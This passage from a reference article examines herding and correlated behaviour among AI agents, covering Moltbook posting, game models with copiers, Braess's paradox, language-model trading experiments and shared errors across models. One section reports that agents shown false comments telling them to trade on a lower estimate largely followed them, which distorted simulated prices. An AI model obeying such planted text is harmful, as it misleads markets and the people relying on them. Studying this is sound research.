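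The owners are a greater difficulty. They gave their agents different instructions, could change them at any time, and could post through the accounts themselves. Feng and colleagues cite an analysis of posting times that traced many of the site's viral episodes to people. De Marzo and colleagues point out that there are too many posts for people to have written most of them. Still, an owner can change what an agent does with a single instruction. When an agent changes its behaviour, the public record does not show whether another agent or its owner caused the change.

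### Why the model has no majority to work with

Moltbook does not meet the first three of the five conditions listed at the start: a common set of actions, a gain from agreeing and a visible aggregate. Private types do vary, because the agents' owners want different things. Most of the agents disappear within weeks, so foresight would make little difference to them.

Vasal's players choose A or B, so a single number, μ, describes the population's choices. The model could still apply with more options. Suppose an agent considers only the present round, and puts weight α on its own preference and 1 − α on the share of others who choose the same option. If nobody else chooses its preferred option, it switches to the most popular one only when α/(1 − α) is smaller than that option's share. With posts spread over many subjects and 5% of them on the leading one, only an agent with α below 0.048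 would switch. With the forecast services split 80 to 20, an agent that prefers the minority option would switch at any α below 0.375. A herd on one subject would still be an equilibrium for any α up to 1/2, but agents that start widely spread would have little reason to move towards it.

The larger problem is that there is no agreed list of subjects. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics, while Feng and colleagues found 861 groups. The two lists give different shares of posts, and the agents saw neither list. The average post calculated by Li and colleagues can't replace μ, because an average of posts, such as one about chess and one about tokens, is not an action that an agent could take.

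The feed does not supply the missing aggregate either, because it can rank posts by score but doesn't show how many agents wrote something similar. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that upvotes in the first 12 days were far more concentrated than posts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts. If 5% of posts were about tokens but received most of the votes, the top of the feed could consist entirely of posts about tokens. Agents also don't all see the same posts, because they read the feed at different times and subscribe to different communities. The players in Poojary and Berry's game learn from a noisy signal because they know how often it is wrong, whereas agents on Moltbook don't know how the feed relates to what the population writes.

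Finally, agents gain little by agreeing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no reward for taking part beyond votes and karma, and more than half of all posts received no upvotes. Votes could still reward agreement if agents wanted them and gave more to posts that resembled the majority's. But the agents Li and colleagues studied did not make their later posts more like their successful ones, so there is little sign that votes worked as a payoff.

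The constant supply of new posts also keeps an early lead from lasting. A forecast service that gets ahead can stay ahead for months, because agents face the same choice every hour. On Moltbook, most posts stop receiving comments within a few hours as agents move on to newer ones.

### Votes and token messages as narrower choices

Voting on the site does have a fixed set of options. Any agent that reads a post can vote it up, vote it down or leave it alone, and can see how others have voted. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes were downvotes, so treating upvotes and downvotes as A and B would give m = 0.994. This value does not establish an almost complete herd, because the usual alternative to an upvote is not voting, and the totals do not show how many agents read a post and left it alone.

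Upvotes also rise less with activity than they do among people. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. This is only indirect evidence about herding, because it compares votes with comments rather than later votes with earlier ones. The public data include vote totals but not voters' names, so researchers cannot check whether a particular agent followed the votes it saw.

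Researchers could find out whether agents on Moltbook follow earlier votes by adding an upvote to randomly chosen new posts and counting the votes that come after. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a similar trial on a human platform, in which a single added upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. If the agents did follow earlier votes, they would probably be copying them or treating them as evidence of quality, since agents gain nothing by matching other votes.

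Outside Moltbook, agents given narrow choices have copied closely. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that agents using a public wiki chose pages, usernames and wordings roughly in proportion to how often each appeared in what they could see.

The token messages are the closest thing on Moltbook to Vasal's choice between products. Agents post them in a fixed format to create and trade tokens in a system called mbc-20. An agent either takes part or does not, and the messages are easy to recognise. They made up 57% of all posts in the data of Feng and colleagues, and 96% of those on 9 February. The daily figure is less certain than the overall share, because Zerhoudi and colleagues place the surge in posts two or three days later and record fewer than half as many posts a day.

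Taking part may also be more rewarding when others do, because a token that nobody else wants is worthless. But if the supply of a token is limited, each additional participant leaves less for the rest, which makes the actions strategic substitutes. Which effect is stronger could change as a token spreads. Li and colleagues, who saw similar messages in their own data, suggest that agents can coordinate quickly when their actions are tied directly to incentives.

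The surge could have happened without any agent following another. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 in the seven days before 8 February to 68,629 in the seven days after. If owners created many of these accounts to collect tokens, the share of token messages would have risen even if no existing agent changed its behaviour. A few highly active accounts could also have raised it, since it is a share of posts, not of agents. A better test would follow agents that were already active before the surge and check whether those that had seen more token messages were more likely to start posting them. It would also need a record of each owner's instructions, which the public data do not include.

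## Trading and road choice, where following the crowd can lower the follower's payoff

Drivers choosing a route all have the same options, as do traders deciding whether to buy a share, whereas the agents on Moltbook did not. But drivers and traders don't gain from making the same choice as others, because each driver who takes a road slows it down and each trader who buys a share raises its price. These actions are strategic substitutes, so an agent that follows the majority can end up worse off.

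### Copiers who follow one another

*Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies very large populations in which a share c of the players are copiers and the rest maximise their payoffs. In equilibrium, each payoff-maximising player takes a best response to what the whole population does, copiers included. All the copiers take the most common action, and their own choices are included in the count.

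Copiers can therefore keep one another choosing an action that nobody else wants. Suppose one of three products is the best whatever other customers do, and 60% of customers are copiers. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the best product. In another, the 40% who maximise their payoffs choose it, while the copiers all choose the same worse product.

With n actions, copiers leave the set of equilibria unchanged if they make up less than 1/n of the population. The most common action always has a share of at least 1/n, so some of the players choosing it must be payoff maximisers, who choose an action only if it is a best response. The theorem assumes that all players have the same payoffs, which rules out private types.

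It also doesn't show whether the population stays at an equilibrium. Suppose drivers divide evenly between two equally good roads, and 30% of them are copiers. At a tie, the model puts all the copiers on the first road. If a traffic counter showed the second road to be slightly busier, the copiers would all switch at once, and that road would have 80% of the traffic until other drivers responded.

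### Two routes and a new link

In the main example in Vyas and colleagues' paper, drivers choose between two routes to the same destination, one through A and one through B. Each route has a wide road with a toll of 1 and a narrow road that costs k times the share of all drivers using it. Without copiers, the drivers split evenly between the routes. If k is 0.8, each driver pays 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4.

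Suppose the authorities then build a free link from A to B, so that drivers can use both narrow roads and avoid both tolls. A narrow road never costs more than 0.8, so every payoff-maximising driver takes the link. Each narrow road then carries all the traffic, and everyone pays 1.6. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver worse off. It occurs in this network when k is above 2/3.

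The table gives the costs at k = 0.8, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Network | Payoff-maximising drivers | Copiers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, no copiers | 1.40 | – | 1.40 |
| Two routes, 60% copiers | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| New link, no copiers | 1.60 | – | 1.60 |
| New link, 60% copiers, all on the route through A | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.53 |
| New link, 60% copiers, all on the link | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

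Copiers never do better than the other drivers in the same equilibrium, because all drivers have the same payoff function and the others choose the best action. When the copiers all go through A, their payoff is −1.80 and the others' is −1.12, because the copiers leave one of the narrow roads much emptier.

With 60% copiers, the link raises the average cost in both equilibria. It lowers the average only if copiers make up more than about 85% of drivers and settle on the link. With that many copiers and no link, copiers would crowd onto one route and push the average cost above 1.60.

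Vyas and colleagues state that the equilibrium in which all copiers take the route through A exists once copiers make up a third of the population. By the paper's definition, they need to make up half. If only 40% of drivers were copiers, the other 60% would be on the link, and the copiers would join them.

Copying can also help everyone if the best choice for each player harms the rest. In another of the paper's examples, players share a communication channel and choose a transmission level of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A player's payoff is its own level times one minus the average level. If all players maximise their payoffs, they all choose 1 and earn nothing. If 80% copy one another at 1/2 and the other 20% choose 1, the average level is 0.6, so the copiers earn 0.2 and the others 0.4. However, something has to start the copiers at 1/2, because no payoff-maximising player would choose it.

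### Copiers in the two-technology game

A calculation made for this reference shows that copiers have more influence when players have private types. It uses Vasal's payoffs, with half the players permanently preferring A and half B, and a share c of all players are copiers. Without copiers, an even split in which every player follows their own type is an equilibrium for any positive α.

Suppose all the copiers are on B and everyone else follows their type. The others divide evenly, so m = −c. A player who prefers A gets α − (1 − α)c from using A and the negative of this from using B. Type-following therefore survives only if

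α ≥ c/(1 + c).

For c = 0.3, the players who prefer A keep choosing it only if α is at least 0.23. Below that, they also switch to B, so the whole population chooses B. A 30% share of copiers can therefore remove an equilibrium in a game with two actions, which would take more than half of the population if everyone had the same payoffs. At α = 0.2, any share of copiers above 25% is enough.

Whether copying lowers the copier's payoff depends on the same threshold. At α = 0.4 and c = 0.3, type-following survives, and a copier that prefers A gets −0.22 from B when it could have got 0.22 from A. At α = 0.2, everyone chooses B, and the same copier gets 0.6 but would get −0.6 if it switched to A. A copier in Vasal's game can therefore do well without considering its payoff, but only because the other players gain enough from matching each other to join the herd.

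### Why following other traders seldom pays

In a market, the price makes it costly to follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested language models in a trading game. Cipriani and Guarino had earlier run the game with 32 finance professionals in London. The asset being traded is worth 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader sees the current price and past trades, and has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In each round, all the traders say what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, and the computer then selects one of them to trade.

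A computer program acts as market maker and sets the price to the asset's expected value, given the trades so far. If the first trader buys, that trader's signal was probably good, so the program raises the price from 50 to 70. If the second trader has a bad signal, the two signals cancel and the asset is worth 50 on average, so buying at 70 would lose 20 on average. Because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, each trader does best by following its own signal. In Banerjee's restaurant example, by contrast, a meal at A costs the same however many people have gone there, so diners can use the crowd's information without paying a higher price.

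In another version, the price moves too slowly. The market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed from 50, while a trader who receives a signal knows that it has. After two purchases, the price is 58, but by the model's formulas a trader with a bad signal should still value the asset at about 69, so buying with the crowd is more profitable.

Hansen and Lee used four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged the results across them. The table shows how often traders followed their signal (buying on a good one and selling on a bad one) and how often they traded with or against the majority regardless of their signal.

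| Behaviour | Full price adjustment: people | Full price adjustment: models | Slow price adjustment: people | Slow price adjustment: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the majority | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

Most of the models' other decisions were to trade on one signal and abstain on the other.

### Why the models did not herd

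The models avoided herding mostly because they ignored the trading record. When prices adjusted slowly, herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of their decisions, but they never chose it. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw a price of 62 after four purchases and one sale. It estimated the asset's value from its own signal alone, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad, and chose to sell on a bad signal. With the trading record included, the asset was worth 83 even with a bad signal.

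The same oversight explains why some models traded against the majority. When earlier purchases had raised the price above 70, a model that valued the asset at no more than 70 would sell regardless of its signal.

Once Hansen and Lee's prompt stated when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15. This shows that models will herd if told when to do so, but not that they can recognise for themselves when herding is optimal. The models behaved almost identically whether each unit of the game's currency was worth nothing or a million pounds.

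A third version held the price at 50, which makes the game much like the cascade among forecast services. The models followed their own signal more than 99% of the time, although herding would have raised their payoff in about a third of decisions. This seems to conflict with *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, in which two advisers who agreed outweighed a model's own signal. The difference may be due to how the information was presented. That experiment gave the models the advisers' verdicts as evidence, whereas these traders saw a list of past purchases and sales and had to infer that it reflected other traders' signals. The trading experiment also asked for a decision on each signal, side by side, which draws attention to the signal. The two experiments used different models as well, so the results don't show that language models in general ignore what others do.

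The models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions when green meant good and red meant bad, but in only 51% when the colours were reversed. In a quarter of decisions with reversed colours, they did the opposite of what the signal indicated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all of these errors, while Llama 3 began to herd in some rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected.

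Liu, in a discussion also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, asks what private information an AI trader would have outside the laboratory, since almost everything available to it is public. If 20 agents read the same report and each follows it, they will make the same trade. Relying on one's own information keeps a market diverse only if traders have different information. Liu also points out that the human results date from before 2009, so professional traders may behave differently now.

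### Markets filled with language models

In another kind of experiment, agents trade with one another and the experimenters compare the price with a known value. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) ran markets in which 20 copies of one model traded for 30 periods. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back all shares for 14 each at the end. Interest on 14 in cash is also 0.7 per period, so the correct share price is 14 throughout.

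In this game, paying 20 makes sense only for a trader who expects to sell the share for more before the end. Later buyers therefore help earlier ones, which gives traders some reason to join a rising market. People readily do so, and the average price in 19 human markets had a root mean squared error of about 21 relative to the correct value. The error was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o, but 4.2 for Grok-2, whose markets had a bubble and a crash, and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed six models. Prices stayed close to 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble.

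Every trader in these markets had the same information, so the results cannot show whether agents give up private information to follow others. Several models could calculate a simple value and trusted it even when the price differed. When the value is harder to calculate, agents may rely more on the price. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders expected recent price movements to continue, as human investors do, and that this measurably affected market stability. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which ran markets of six agents for 50 periods, found that models differed widely. It suggests that markets in earlier experiments may have been calm because they included few kinds of agent.

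*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on language-model traders and finds mixed evidence of herding. It contrasts Hansen and Lee's results with a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating a report contained, even a fake one. None of the studies it reviews applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets.

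### Agents that trade alike without seeing one another

Agents with the same weights and similar prompts can trade alike without any of them following another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of correlation by giving seven models the same 64 market descriptions. These varied the gap between price and fair value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered separately, so none could follow the others.

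For each model, Ross and colleagues estimated how much of its trading was a response to the gap between price and value, and set that part aside. They then checked whether the remaining parts moved together across models. If the remainders have variance V and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average over N agents is

(1 − r)V/N + rV.

The term (1 − r)V/N shrinks towards zero as more agents join, but rV stays the same, so rV is the lower limit on the variance. With V at 0.021 and rV at 0.010, r is about 0.48. Averaging the remainders of any number of such models therefore removes at most about half of the variance, roughly what averaging those of two independent models would remove.

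The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. But seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent observations. The remainder also includes responses to trends and analysts' views. Two good models might both be right to react to these, so the remainder is not simply error. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, and define the remainder only as what the price gap does not explain.

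In simulated markets, the effect of agents acting alike depended on how good their shared information was. The fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and agents saw a noisy estimate of it. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the fair value. In markets with only language models, the average gap between the price and the fair value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

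The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. An agent that believed them would value a share worth 120 at 92 to 96 and sell it at 100. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Every order had pushed the price towards its true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did so, along with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 68% of those from Google's Gemini model.

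The false comments also instructed agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result may partly reflect agents obeying text in the prompt. Adding more agents made the price less accurate because they all had the same misleading text. An agent with different news sources could have traded against the others and profited from their error.

### Hiding what the others do

Agents may act alike because they follow each other or because they share a model or news source. An experimenter can separate these causes by having the same agents decide twice with the same private information, once with the others' actions visible and once with them hidden, like the usage counter in the forecast example.

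If 80 of 100 agents buy when they can't see the others and 92 buy when they can, most of the agreement exists without any following. The experimenter should also compare each agent's two decisions, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

In a market, the price also reveals what others have done, so hiding the list of trades is not enough. In both runs, the experimenter could give every agent the same prices from an earlier session. A third run could show a made-up record in which most traders sold. Copiers would switch to selling, while agents that agreed only because they share a model would still buy.

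Ross and colleagues used 64 descriptions that amount to the half of this test in which the record is hidden, and the models' trades were still correlated. The models' explanations in Hansen and Lee's experiments suggest that hiding the record would have changed few of their decisions.

Trading agents can agree because they read the same documents or because they run the same model, and each cause needs its own test. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varies the fraction of retrieved documents that the agents have in common. If the model stays the same, any change in agreement must come from the documents. Running some agents on a different model, while all of them read the same documents, would show how much of the agreement comes from the model.

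### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several models would reduce correlated trading only if they made different mistakes, and research on exam questions suggests that they often do not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

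Random picking is a low baseline for judging how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. In a test of Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes many of these errors to an attractive wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

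Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring to show the effect such correlation can have when no firm copies another. Each of 20 firms used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20% had none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be error.

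Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher across families.

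The arithmetic explains why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept a false claim with probability e, and their errors have correlation r, both accept it with probability

e² + re(1 − e).

If two agents each have an error rate e of 0.2, lowering the correlation r between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering e to 0.15 would reduce that chance from 9.8% to 8.6% even if r rose to 0.5. More capable models can therefore make fewer joint mistakes even as their errors become more alike, if their error rates fall enough. False information that reaches every agent can raise both e and r, as the false comments in Ross and colleagues' markets probably did.
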